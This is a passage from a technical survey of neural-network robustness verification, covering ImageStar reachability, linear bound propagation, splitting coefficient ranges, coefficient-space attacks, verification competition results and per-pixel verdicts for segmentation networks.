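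Two older methods enclose the same graph more loosely. The zonotope method, used in the verifier DeepZ, requires a shape that is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot use a triangle. The polytope method, used in DeepPoly, keeps only one lower and one upper bound for each neuron.

| Method | Permitted values of $\beta$ | Area |
|---|---|---|
| ImageStar | from $\max(0,\ -1+\alpha)$ to $0.5 + 0.25\alpha$ | 1.5 |
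| Polytope | from $0$ to $0.5 + 0.25\alpha$ | 2 |
| Zonotope | from $-0.25 + 0.25\alpha$ to $0.5 + 0.25\alpha$ | 3 |

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph, so it would give the exact lowest margin if the network had only this one uncertain neuron and a linear score after it. The triangles lose accuracy when several neurons are uncertain. Suppose two neurons both compute $-1 + \alpha$ and the margin is $0.5 + \beta_1 - \beta_2$. The true outputs are always equal, so the margin is always 0.5. But the two triangles allow $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 0.75$ at $\alpha = 1$, which gives a margin of −0.25, so the verifier returns "unknown".

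This weakness affects every method that relaxes one neuron at a time. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, examines the tightest of these methods, which uses the same triangles and solves the resulting linear program in full. The perturbation radius this method can certify is usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius complete verification can certify.

Max-pooling layers raise the same difficulty, because the largest value in a block may depend on the coefficients. In another example by Tran and colleagues, a block contains $4 + \alpha$, 3, 2 and 0, again with $\alpha$ between −2 and 2. The exact method splits the set at $\alpha = -1$, where the largest value changes from 3 to $4 + \alpha$. The approximate method introduces a coefficient $\beta$ that is at least 3, at least $4 + \alpha$ and at most 6. The upper bound stays at 6 for every $\alpha$, even at $\alpha = -2$, where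 the true maximum is 3. The slanted bound $4.5 + 0.75\alpha$ would also be valid, and exact at both ends of the range.

### Linear programs and relaxed reachability

The verifier needs a neuron's range to determine whether the neuron requires a split or a triangle. For a coefficient box, the short sum of absolute values gives the exact range of every neuron up to the first ReLU layer. After that layer, the triangles constrain the new coefficients in terms of the old ones, so a sum that uses only the separate range of each coefficient overestimates the neurons' ranges.

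Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes $1.5 + \beta - \alpha$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the triangle above. A linear program with the triangle's three inequalities as constraints gives the neuron's true range, 0.5 to 3.5. The neuron is therefore always positive, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. If the verifier instead used only the separate ranges of $\alpha$ (−2 to 2) and $\beta$ (0 to 1), it would get a range of −0.5 to 4.5. Because that range includes negative values, the verifier would add an unnecessary triangle and overestimate the output by up to 0.4.

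Tran and colleagues use the quick estimate to discard the neurons that clearly keep their sign, and solve linear programs for the rest. They do the same to find which values in a max-pooling block can be the largest. Finally, a linear program for each rival class can find the correct class's smallest lead over that class. The linear programs take up nearly all the running time. In one of their tests on VGG19, the ReLU and max-pooling layers took 190 seconds, while the convolutional and fully connected layers took 6 seconds.

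A follow-up by largely the same group, *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (2021), lets the user choose what percentage of the linear programs to solve. For the remaining neurons, the verifier builds the triangle from the quick estimate. The result stays sound because a triangle over too wide a range still contains the true graph, but it may be too loose to prove the property. For networks meant to be verified, the follow-up also recommends using few ReLU layers and average pooling, which needs no linear programs.

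The resulting loss of accuracy varies widely from one network to another. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) reports tests on networks that classify graphs, such as models of power grids. Using the quick estimate for 90% of the uncertain neurons made one verification task 8.7 times as fast, but reduced the number of verified graphs from nine to six. On a model of cascading failures in a power grid, every setting verified as many graphs as the full set of linear programs did, and ran between two and nine times as fast.

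### The experiments of 2020

Tran and colleagues first tested the approximate ImageStar method on three networks for MNIST digits, using their darkening attack on 100 pictures. In the hardest setting, the brightness threshold was 240 and the darkened pixels could keep up to 1.5% of their value.

| Network | Proved by ImageStar | Time | Proved by polytope method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 71% | 119 s | 65% | 54 s |
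| Medium | 88% | 2,462 s | 38% | 3,148 s |
| Large | 99% | 1,523 s | out of memory | – |

ImageStar's advantage over the polytope method grew with the size of the network, as expected if each layer adds to the error of the one before. The running time depended strongly on the width of the coefficient ranges. With a brightness threshold of 250, ImageStar proved 99% of the cases on the medium network both when the darkened pixels could keep up to 0.5% of their value and when they could keep up to 1.5%, but tripling the width raised the time from 52 to 749 seconds.

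The zonotope method proved none of the cases in these tests. For one picture of a zero, it allowed class scores in the hundreds, both positive and negative, while the ImageStar scores stayed between about −8 and 8. This result understates how well zonotopes perform, because Tran and colleagues used their own implementation. When they ran the original DeepZ software on a CIFAR-10 network, ImageStar verified only slightly more pictures, and DeepZ was faster on large input sets.

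In the experiments on VGG16 and VGG19, each input set was a segment covering only 1 or 2 ten-millionths of the path from a bell-pepper photograph to its DeepFool version. The success rates were 85% for VGG16 and 95% or 100% for VGG19. These results are less impressive than they look, because the input sets were so small and the polytope method achieved the same rates.

On such a segment, the input hardly changes. A pixel that DeepFool altered by 10 brightness steps moves by at most two millionths of a step. At a brightness of 100, this is less than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers, so a single-precision program might not register the change. The output hardly changes either. In one proof for VGG19, the score for "bell pepper" stayed near 6.33 and the score for the closest rival shown, "strawberry", stayed near 6.22. Each varied by less than a millionth, which is less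 than 1/100,000 of the gap between them.

The failure at 98% of the attack is similar. VGG19 scored "strawberry" highest throughout the segment, by about 0.009, so running the network once on any picture in the segment would have given the same classification. The approximate method returned "unknown". The VGG results show that the software can carry a set through a network of this size, but they provide little evidence that VGG16 or VGG19 withstands a disturbance of any practical strength.

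### Why large input sets are hard

Tran and colleagues hypothesise that all existing methods that scale to large networks, including their own, do so only for small input sets. They write that most earlier work had emphasised the size of the network rather than the size of the input set. A larger input set makes more neurons uncertain, which increases running time and memory use and loosens the result.

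Halfway along the path to the altered picture, doubling the length of the segment raised the exact method's time on VGG19 from 234 to 1,770 seconds and the approximate method's from 72 to 197 seconds.

The approximate method keeps one set instead of a growing number of them, but that set needs more memory. Every triangle adds a coefficient and another noise image, which must pass through all the later layers. The first layers of VGG19 produce arrays of 224 by 224 by 64 values, about 3.2 million. If 100 neurons in the first ReLU layer are uncertain, the 100 new noise images occupy 2.4 gigabytes. A list of two noise images can therefore grow into thousands inside the network, and each uncertain neuron reduces the advantage of starting with only two coefficients.

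Narrower coefficient ranges help more directly. If the ranges are so narrow that no neuron's input changes sign, the network is linear over the whole feasible set, and both the exact and the approximate method reduce to a single sum. A verifier can also split a wide range into narrow ones and verify each separately. With one noise image, the number of pieces grows in proportion to the width of the range, but with $r$ noise images, cutting every range into $k$ parts gives $k^r$ pieces.

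### NNV3 and other verifiers since 2020

NNV is an open-source MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes its third version, which extends the ImageStar method beyond images by defining a star set whose centre and generators can be arrays of any shape. For video, each generator is a short clip that spreads a disturbance over several frames. In a test with ten four-frame clips of MNIST digits, NNV3 proved seven robust to changes of up to 3/255 in every pixel value. Another variant applies bounded noise to the network's weights instead of its input, for example to represent rounding errors.

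Tumlin and colleagues also compared the exact, approximate and relaxed methods on small networks, with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. On 20 problems, the approximate method proved ten properties and took 0.7 seconds per problem on average. The exact method proved only eight because it ran out of time on nine problems. Relaxed reachability with half of the linear programs took 0.3 seconds but proved only one property. But on 50 problems from reinforcement learning, the relaxed method proved 32 properties, as many as the approximate method, in about half the time.

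The size of the input set still matters. For a small residual network on MNIST, NNV3 and a commercial library from MathWorks both proved all 25 test images robust at every radius tried. As the radius grew from 1/255 to 8/255, NNV3's time rose from 6 to 35 seconds, while the library, which uses the polytope method, took about 10 seconds throughout. On OVAL21, a harder set of 30 problems with convolutional networks, NNV3's approximate method proved none, found counterexamples for ten and left the other 20 undecided.

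At the 2026 verification competition, NNV came fifth among 13 tools in the main track, with 1,149.5 of a possible 2,400 points. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344. For each problem, NNV first runs the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample. It then tries relaxed reachability, then a tighter approximation, then the exact method, until it has a proof or runs out of time. Two other entrants also use star sets. n2v, a Python successor to NNV, came eighth, and nnenum came eleventh.

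Ladner and colleagues' results show where these tools do as well as others and where they do worse. The table gives the number of properties each tool reported as proved.

| Problem set | Varying inputs | NNV | n2v | nnenum | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 59 | 53 | 59 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 130 | 80 | 139 | 139 |
| cGAN (generated street pictures) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
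| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 93 | 0 | not entered | 127 |
| VGG16 | up to 150,528 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

NNV's total for CIFAR-100 may include answers that are not worst-case proofs, because the tool can switch to a probabilistic method for large networks. VGG16 was one of the main demonstrations of star-based verification in 2020, but the star-based tools in this table proved none of its 18 properties. The winner proved all 18, including some that allow changes to every pixel value.

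Star sets work better when few inputs vary, as in verification over a short list of noise images. The cGAN problems show that this advantage is not enough on its own. In these problems, five numbers control a network that generates a picture, and a second network uses the picture to estimate the distance to a vehicle. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, and even the winner proved only eight properties.

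The difference between the tools is partly hardware. NNV runs its set computations on CPUs, while α,β-CROWN runs on a GPU. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on the neurons without solving a linear program for each, and tightens the bounds by branch and bound. NNV was slower, but neither it nor n2v gave any answers that the organisers listed as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, whereas nnenum gave 58.

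Vibecheck, which came second with 2,278.6 points, combines star sets with zonotopes, linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck proved 16 of the 18 VGG16 properties. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and ImageStar co-author Stanley Bak, had the AI system Claude Code write the program over two months.

For networks with very large outputs, NNV's developers now recommend a statistical guarantee instead of exact or approximate sets. *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, a page of the NNV3 documentation, calls deterministic methods impractical for such networks. It gives the example of a segmentation network for street scenes that produces 256 by 512 by 19 scores, about 2.5 million. At that size, each noise image in the output set takes up 20 megabytes, and every uncertain neuron along the way adds another image.

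## Verifying and attacking in the space of coefficients

The ImageStar method carries a set of pictures through the network. A verifier can instead treat the coefficients themselves as the network's input. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the noise images, keep the original image $x_0$ fixed, and define

$$g(\lambda) = f(x_0 + V\lambda).$$

The function $g$ takes $r$ coefficients and returns the class scores. The network predicts $y$ throughout the feasible set exactly when $g$ gives class $y$ the highest score at every point of the coefficient box. Verifying robustness in an $\ell_\infty$ ball is the same kind of problem, with a box of $n$ pixel values instead of $r$ coefficients. Any verifier that accepts a box of inputs can therefore check $g$.

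### Folding the noise images into the first layer

The sum $x_0 + V\lambda$ is itself a linear layer, with weights $V$ and bias $x_0$. If the network's own first layer computes $Wx + b$, the two layers merge into one:

$$W(x_0 + V\lambda) + b = (WV)\lambda + (Wx_0 + b).$$

The merged layer has weights $WV$ and bias $Wx_0 + b$, and the rest of the network is unchanged. The ImageStar method computes the same products in its first step, but with the merged layer, the verifier needs no special code for sets of images.

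Merging makes a fully connected layer much smaller but a convolutional layer larger. A fully connected layer of 1,000 neurons that takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as input has about 150 million weights, and merging with two noise images reduces this to 2,000. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels has only 1,728 weights because it applies the same filters at every position. The noise images differ from place to place, so the merged layer needs separate weights for each position, a total of 6.4 million for two noise images. It is therefore better to leave the convolution unchanged and put $V$ in front of it as a separate layer with 301,056 weights.

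Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, call such an addition a semantic perturbation layer, and they extend it beyond weighted sums. For brightness and contrast, with pixel values between 0 and 1, their layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1), \qquad z = (1+\lambda_c)\,x_0 + \lambda_b.$$

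The value $z$ follows the noise-image model exactly, and the two ReLUs then clip each pixel to the valid range. Similarly, changing the saturation moves each pixel's colour values along a straight line, so one noise image describes the change until some pixel turns fully grey or fully saturated. Changing the hue moves the colour values along a path of connected straight segments, which a few more ReLUs can reproduce.

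The bias of the extended network contains the picture, so every picture needs its own network. Storage can also be a problem. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, calculate that a fully connected layer for hue, saturation or lightness would take more than 60 gigabytes for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Most of its weights are zero, so they use a sparse layer.

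### What separate pixel ranges lose

Each problem in the annual verification competition consists of a network file and a property file. The property file, written in the VNN-LIB format, defines a counterexample as an input within stated bounds that the network assigns to a different class. A tool proves the property by showing that no such input exists. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes robustness problems over one or several boxes of inputs, and most verifiers are built for boxes.

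With the extended network, the property file for two noise images needs only the bounds on their two coefficients, because the network file encodes how the pixels are linked. Bounds on the pixels themselves could not describe weighted sums of the noise images, because they would let each pixel vary independently. For a photograph with 150,528 values, linking the pixels in the property file would take 150,526 linear equations.

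Treating each pixel's range separately loses precision from the first layer on. In the two-by-two example, the left pixels always differ by 60, but their separate ranges allow any difference from 30 to 90. A neuron that computes $x_1 - x_3 - 50$ therefore equals 10 for every feasible image, but a verifier that uses pixel ranges bounds it between −20 and 40. The verifier then has to approximate a ReLU that is always active, and the error spreads to later layers. Many first-layer filters in image classifiers detect edges by computing such differences.

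Mohapatra and colleagues measured how much the extra layer helps by computing the largest change of hue, saturation or lightness that a verifier could certify for each picture, first with a separate range for each pixel and then with the extra layer. The table gives averages for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons. Hue runs from 0 to 6, and saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

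| Change | Separate pixel ranges | Extra layer | Extra layer and splitting | Smallest failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

The last column comes from an attack that tried a grid of values, so the true limit lies between the last two columns. For lightness, the extra layer alone made the certified change 47 times as large. Splitting the range into pieces multiplied it by another five, which brought it close to the smallest change known to cause a failure.

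Brückner and Lomuscio found an even larger difference for blur. The older method gives each pixel a separate range based on its neighbours. With this method and 3 by 3 kernels, their verifier certified none of 197 problems on four sets of networks and found counterexamples for 196. The networks do get these pictures wrong, but each pixel may have taken its value from a different neighbour, which no single blur would produce. With the blur in an extra layer and one coefficient for its strength, the same verifier could certify most of the problems for small kernels.

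### Linear bounds over the coefficient box

The three best tools of the 2022 competition all combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound. Linear bound propagation, the technique behind the polytope method, encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$s z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l} \qquad \text{for any slope } s \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

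The verifier starts from the margin and works back through the layers. Where a ReLU raises the margin, the verifier substitutes the lower line, and where it reduces the margin, the upper line. At the input, a single linear bound remains, $M \ge d + a \cdot \lambda$, with one number $a_i$ per coefficient. Its lowest value over the coefficient box is

$$d + a \cdot m - \sum_i \rho_i\,|a_i|,$$

where $m_i$ is again the midpoint of the $i$-th range and $\rho_i$ half its width.

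For example, let a single coefficient $\lambda$ lie between −4 and 4, and let the margin be

$$M = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda - 1).$$

The margin never drops below 1. The first ReLU has the lower line $s\lambda$. The input of the second runs from −5 to 3, so its upper line is $\tfrac38(\lambda + 4)$. Together they give

$$M \ge -0.5 + \big(s - \tfrac38\big)\lambda.$$

The lowest value of this bound is −2 for $s = 0$, −3 for $s = 1$ and −0.5 for $s = \tfrac38$. The tool α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds by adjusting such slopes with gradient ascent. Here even the best slope leaves the bound below zero, so the verifier cannot yet certify the label.

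A simpler technique, interval bound propagation, keeps only the range of each neuron, not which coefficients caused it. When the same few coefficients affect every pixel, this discards a lot of information. Henriksen and Lomuscio found that the intervals are often very loose for bias fields. When they trained networks for robustness, linear bounds gave better accuracy and up to 31% higher certified robustness than intervals did.

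A verifier can also keep the pixels as inputs and change only the final minimisation. The range formula for weighted sums of pixels then gives the lowest value of the linear bound over the feasible set, and this value is the same as with the extra layer. In 2025, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen made this kind of change to GPUPoly, a verifier that runs on graphics processors, to handle attacks on a few unknown pixels. A box of coefficients cannot represent these attacks.

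### Splitting the coefficient ranges

In the example with the bound of −0.5, splitting the range of $\lambda$ at zero proves that the margin never falls below 1. When $\lambda$ is between −4 and 0, both ReLUs are zero and the margin is exactly 1. When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 4, the first ReLU equals $\lambda$ and the second is below $0.75\lambda$, so the margin is at least $1 + 0.25\lambda$.

Splitting works because narrower ranges reduce the maximum error. At an uncertain ReLU, the upper line is at most a quarter of the input range's width above the true output. If the verifier halves every coefficient range, it also halves the input range of every neuron in the first layer, and some neurons stop changing sign.

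Cutting each of $r$ coefficient ranges into $k$ parts gives $k^r$ boxes, so the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. With ten parts per range, two coefficients give 100 boxes and twenty give $10^{20}$, which would take more than three million years to check at a million boxes per second. Branch and bound reduces the work by splitting only the boxes on which the bound is inconclusive, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially if most ranges need many cuts. For problems with many inputs, verifiers usually split on the sign of a neuron instead.

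Splitting takes little computation when there is only one coefficient. Brückner and Lomuscio tested box blur, sharpening and camera shake at four angles, with kernels from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 pixels and five maximum strengths. They ran every combination on 45 MNIST problems and on 50 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet18, a network of 11.7 million parameters. In all 11,400 cases, the verifier found either a proof or a counterexample within its 30-minute limit, so the differences in the results reflect the networks rather than the weakness of the verifier. An MNIST problem took about two seconds on average, and a ResNet18 problem took between one and five minutes.

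For a 9 by 9 kernel at full strength, the MNIST networks were robust to sharpening in 43 of the 45 cases, to camera shake in 36 at 90° and 13 at 135°, and to box blur in nine. ResNet18 was robust to sharpening for 40 of its 50 pictures and to box blur for ten. Brückner and Lomuscio conclude that kernel size and strength affect the chance of a proof far more than network size does.

Deep networks may need very narrow pieces, and the right width is hard to guess. Equal pieces have to be narrow enough for the hardest part of the range, which wastes time elsewhere. Repeated halving wastes time on pieces that are still too wide. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's tool VeeP predicts a suitable width from its previous steps. It fits two curves as functions of the width $\delta$:

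- the certified width per unit of time, modelled as $\alpha\,\delta\,e^{-\beta\delta}$;
- the lower bound on the margin, modelled as $\alpha' + \beta' e^{\gamma\delta}$.

VeeP then chooses the width with the highest speed among those predicted to give a positive margin. A wrong prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because GPUPoly still has to verify each piece. If GPUPoly fails on a piece of width $10^{-5}$, VeeP stops and treats the network as failing there, even though it has not found a counterexample.

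Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen set the target in each test to the smallest change for which a grid search had found an error. With a time limit of 90 minutes in most tests, VeeP certified 96% of that distance on average, compared with 74% for repeated halving and 73% for equal pieces. In tests without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as halving and 10.2 times as fast as equal pieces. The gap was widest on large networks. For brightness changes on AlexNet, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, VeeP certified 92% of the distance, while halving certified 6%.

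Adding a second coefficient made the same tests much slower. On an MNIST network with 50,000 neurons, VeeP took an average of 1.9 minutes to certify brightness alone and 54.5 minutes to certify brightness and contrast together, even though the target ranges were slightly narrower when the two were combined.

The bias-field problems of the 2022 competition have 16 coefficients, each of which may vary by 0.06. The classifier has eight convolutional layers and about 45,000 neurons, and the tools had five minutes per picture. Müller and colleagues report these results:

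| Tool | Reported as proved | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 69 | 1 | 0 |
| VeriNet | 69 | 1 | 0 |
| MN-BaB | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Marabou | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CGDTest | 71 | 0 | 1 |
| VERAPAK | 71 | 0 | 1 |

α,β-CROWN and VeriNet settled nearly every problem, so 16 coefficients are within reach for a network of this size, even though cutting each range just once would already give 65,536 boxes. nnenum, which uses star sets, proved only four.

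The last two rows of the table are not evidence of robustness. CGDTest searches for counterexamples by gradient descent and cannot prove that none exists. VERAPAK entered the competition with a search over separate points. The organisers could refute a claim of robustness only if another tool found a counterexample, so they counted 71 such claims from each of these two tools as correct. CGDTest came second on these problems, five points behind the winner, but it gave 41 incorrect answers over the whole competition.

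Splitting has also worked on larger networks. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* presents VeriNetBF, an extension of VeriNet that splits the coefficient ranges and uses graphics processors. It can analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs.

Because the noise-image model is linear, it avoids an obstacle that arises in verifying rotations. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that if a verifier certifies a set of pictures with a single set of linear bounds, the proof also covers every weighted average of those pictures. Averages of rotated pictures are not rotated pictures, and some may even show a different object, so no such proof can exist for a wide range of angles. A feasible set built from noise images already contains all its weighted averages.

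For rotations, Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that ordinary splitting would need about 40,000 pieces. They developed a version that needs less computation. It computes the range of each neuron for every piece, merges these ranges, and then uses one set of linear bounds for all the pieces. On an MNIST network, the certified angle was 0.6° without splitting and 2.5° with ten pieces treated this way. With 100 pieces for every half degree, the certified angle rose to 46°, close to the 51° at which the smallest failure was found. On a CIFAR-10 network, the certified angle reached only 15°, while the attack first succeeded at 38°.

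### An exact answer for one coefficient

With a single noise image, the feasible set is a line segment, and a verifier can compute the network's behaviour on it exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, divide the segment into pieces on which the network is linear. Let $t$ run from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. Before the first ReLU layer, every neuron changes linearly along the segment. If a neuron has the value $z_0$ at the start and $z_1$ at the end, and the signs differ, it crosses zero at

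$$t = \frac{z_0}{z_0 - z_1}.$$

Their example is a small network that uses a person's age and income to compute a loan-approval score and a premium. They take the line segment from age 20 with an income of \$30,000 to age 30 with an income of \$50,000. Along it, one neuron rises from −1 to 2, crossing zero at $t = 1/3$, and the other falls from 4 to −2, crossing zero at $t = 2/3$. These crossings divide the segment into three pieces, and the network is linear on each.

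In a deeper network, the algorithm applies the same formula within each piece at every later ReLU layer until it reaches the class scores. On each final piece, the difference between the score of class $y$ and that of any other class is linear in the coefficient, so running the network at the endpoints of the pieces is enough to find the worst coefficient on the whole segment.

With $\ell$ ReLU layers of $d$ neurons each, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to $d^{\ell}$. The earlier exact method that Sotoudeh and Thakur compare with handles sets of any dimension, and its corresponding limit is $2^{d\ell}$. In practice most neurons keep their sign along the segment, and the computation often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 neurons. VGG16 has 13.6 million neurons, so following the whole path from a bell-pepper photograph to its attacked version would be a much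 larger task.

Analyzing a network exactly along a line can reveal failures that sampled points miss. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and varied the distance to an approaching plane. In a range where the network otherwise advised "weak left", they found a short interval of "strong left" that did not appear in a plot of sampled distances.

The method applies directly to problems with one coefficient, such as blur of variable strength. For problems with several coefficients, Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest analysing selected lines through the coefficient box before starting a slower complete search. A misclassified point on any line proves that the network isn't robust over the whole box, but if there are none, the space between the lines is still unchecked. The method doesn't apply to a range of rotations, because it forms a curve in image space.

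### Searching for bad coefficients

An attack on the coefficients looks for a $\lambda$ with a negative margin. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in one coefficient on the margin is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial \lambda_i} = v_i \cdot \nabla_x M,$$

where $\nabla_x M$ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values. One backward pass through the network gives this gradient, and each coefficient then needs only one product with its noise image. A projected gradient attack repeats the step

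$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(\lambda_i - \eta\,\rho_i\,\mathrm{sign}\big(v_i \cdot \nabla_x M\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and "clip" resets a coefficient that has passed one of its bounds to that bound. The factor $\rho_i$ makes the steps proportional to the width of each range. An attack that moved the pixels directly would have to find the nearest feasible image after every step, which is a harder calculation.

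For a linear score, the gradient is the same everywhere, so we can find the worst corner of the box from the signs of the products $w \cdot v_i$, without searching all $2^r$ corners. A neural network's gradient varies with the input, so the worst point may lie inside the box.

An attack on the earlier example, $M = \big|\,|\lambda_1| - 5\,\big| - 1$, can overshoot such a point. If it starts at $\lambda_1 = 1$, where raising the coefficient lowers the margin, a single long step to the bound ends at $\lambda_1 = 10$, where the margin is 4. Steps of length 1 reach $\lambda_1 = 5$, where the margin is −1 and the network fails. An attack that starts at the original image may not move, because $\lambda_1 = 0$ is a peak of the margin and software commonly returns a gradient of zero there. Attacks therefore usually start from several random points.

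An attack can miss a narrow failure even with many starting points. Mohapatra and colleagues describe an attacker who tries a million angles between 0° and 90°. The network may be correct at 30° and at 30.00009° but fail between them. Testing a grid of points proves robustness only if the margin cannot change too fast between them. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of a single coefficient, test points spaced $h$ apart that cover the whole range prove robustness when the margin exceeds $Lh/2$ at each of them. It is difficult to find an $L$ that is valid for the network and small enough to be useful.

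A search over few parameters can be both thorough and fast. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) present GeoRobust, which finds the worst geometric transformation of a photograph for ResNet50 with high precision in a few seconds on average. Among the 18 ImageNet classifiers they examined, those with more parameters tended to be more robust.

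When an over-approximation is inconclusive, a successful attack can settle the case, because running the original network on the picture $x_0 + V\lambda$ confirms the failure. The failure may disappear when the pixels are rounded to whole brightness values for storage in an image file, so the test is worth repeating on the rounded picture. Many verifiers run an attack before or during the search for a proof, to avoid spending hours trying to prove a false property.

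The rules of the 2022 competition relied on this kind of check. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply the counterexample. On a problem about predicting the remaining life of aircraft components, α,β-CROWN reported a violation and CGDTest reported that the property held. α,β-CROWN had not saved its counterexample to disk, so the organisers penalised it. Its developers produced the counterexample after the scoring, which proved that the violation was real.

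## Pixel-by-pixel robustness in segmentation networks

One counterexample shows that a classifier is not robust on an image, because the image has only one label. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so a verifier checks each pixel separately, and researchers need a way to combine thousands of results.

Papers on segmentation state the noise-image model more explicitly than papers on any other task. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (2021) introduced the verification of segmentation networks. Pal and colleagues took the unknown-bounded attack from it and gave a formula with one coefficient per pixel, and Hashemi and colleagues rewrote the formula with $r$ noise images. The three papers share wording partly because Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University is an author of all of them, as well as of the ImageStar paper.

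One segmentation metric divides by the number of attacked pixels, so the threat model has to state which pixels an attack changes. Describing the attack with a few coefficients also keeps the input small when the output is very large. For example, the network in NNV's tutorial *Semantic Segmentation* computes 180,224 scores for a 128-by-128-pixel image with 11 classes.

### From one input set to a verdict for each pixel

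The verifier passes the feasible set through the network only once. This produces a set of possible score arrays, which gives a lower and an upper bound on each class's score at each pixel. For each pixel, Hashemi and colleagues then take the class with the highest lower bound. If this bound is strictly above the upper bounds of all the other classes, the pixel has the same label throughout the feasible set.

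Suppose the score for "road" at one pixel of a street picture lies between 3 and 5, "pavement" between 1 and 2, and "car" between −1 and 0. The lowest score for "road" is higher than the highest score for either of the others, so the label is always "road". If "pavement" could reach 3.5, its range would overlap with that of "road", and comparing them would not settle the label.

The score ranges of two classes can overlap even when a pixel's label never changes. Suppose the score for "road" is $2 + \lambda$ and the score for "pavement" is $1 + \lambda$, with $\lambda$ between −1 and 1. The ranges are 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, so they overlap, although "road" always leads by 1. Solving a linear program for the smallest lead avoids this loss of precision.

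Finding both ends of every score's range exactly takes a long time when the output is large. A network for M2NIST, a dataset with several digits per picture, computes 59,136 scores, so this would take 118,272 linear programs, or about 20 minutes at 0.01 seconds each. At the same speed, street pictures of 720 by 960 pixels with 12 classes would take 46 hours.

### Robust, non-robust and unknown pixels

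Hashemi and colleagues call a pixel robust if it keeps its original label in every feasible image, non-robust if it loses that label in every feasible image, and unknown if it keeps the label in some feasible images and loses it in others.

This use of "non-robust" is unusually strict, because robustness researchers normally count one label-changing perturbation as a failure. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2021), for instance, measures a pixel's robustness by the smallest perturbation that changes its label. Verifiers for classifiers follow the same convention. In an example from MathWorks documentation, the software sorts 500 images into 493 "verified", 2 "violated" and 5 "unproven".

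Hashemi and colleagues define a pixel as unknown whether it loses its label for 99.9% of the coefficient box or for 0.1%. If the feasible set contains the original picture, no pixel can be non-robust, so every pixel that loses its label anywhere in the set is unknown. The set does contain the original picture in NNV's M2NIST tutorial, where each pixel value may move up or down by 0.005.

The rule based on score ranges marks some pixels as unknown even though their labels never change, because the verifier has overestimated their ranges. It also marks some non-robust pixels as unknown. For example, a road pixel that becomes "pavement" for some coefficients and "building" for all the others never keeps its label, but the rule marks it as unknown because no single class has the highest score for all coefficients. The following table compares the verdicts.

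| Label over the feasible set, compared with the original | By definition | By score ranges | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same, with tight ranges | robust | robust | verified |
| Always the same, with loose ranges | robust | unknown | unproven |
| Different for some coefficients | unknown | unknown | violated, once a search finds an example |
| Always different, one wrong class | non-robust | non-robust, or unknown if the ranges are loose | violated |
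| Always different, several wrong classes | non-robust | unknown | violated |

Published explanations of "unknown" differ. Hashemi and colleagues use it to mean that some perturbations actually change the label the network gives a pixel. Pal and colleagues use it for pixels whose robustness the verifier cannot guarantee. The NNV3 documentation attributes the overlap between score ranges to a loose over-approximation, which suggests that a better verifier would remove it. That is true of the road pixel with scores $2 + \lambda$ and $1 + \lambda$, but no verifier can remove the overlap at a pixel whose label actually changes.

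The sources also differ on which label a pixel must keep to count as robust. Hashemi and colleagues use the label the network gives the pixel in the original picture. Pal and colleagues write that a robust pixel keeps its "correct classification", and the NNV3 documentation also refers to the correct class. The difference matters when the network mislabels a pixel in the original picture. A road pixel that the network labels "pavement" in every feasible picture is robust by the first standard but not by the second.

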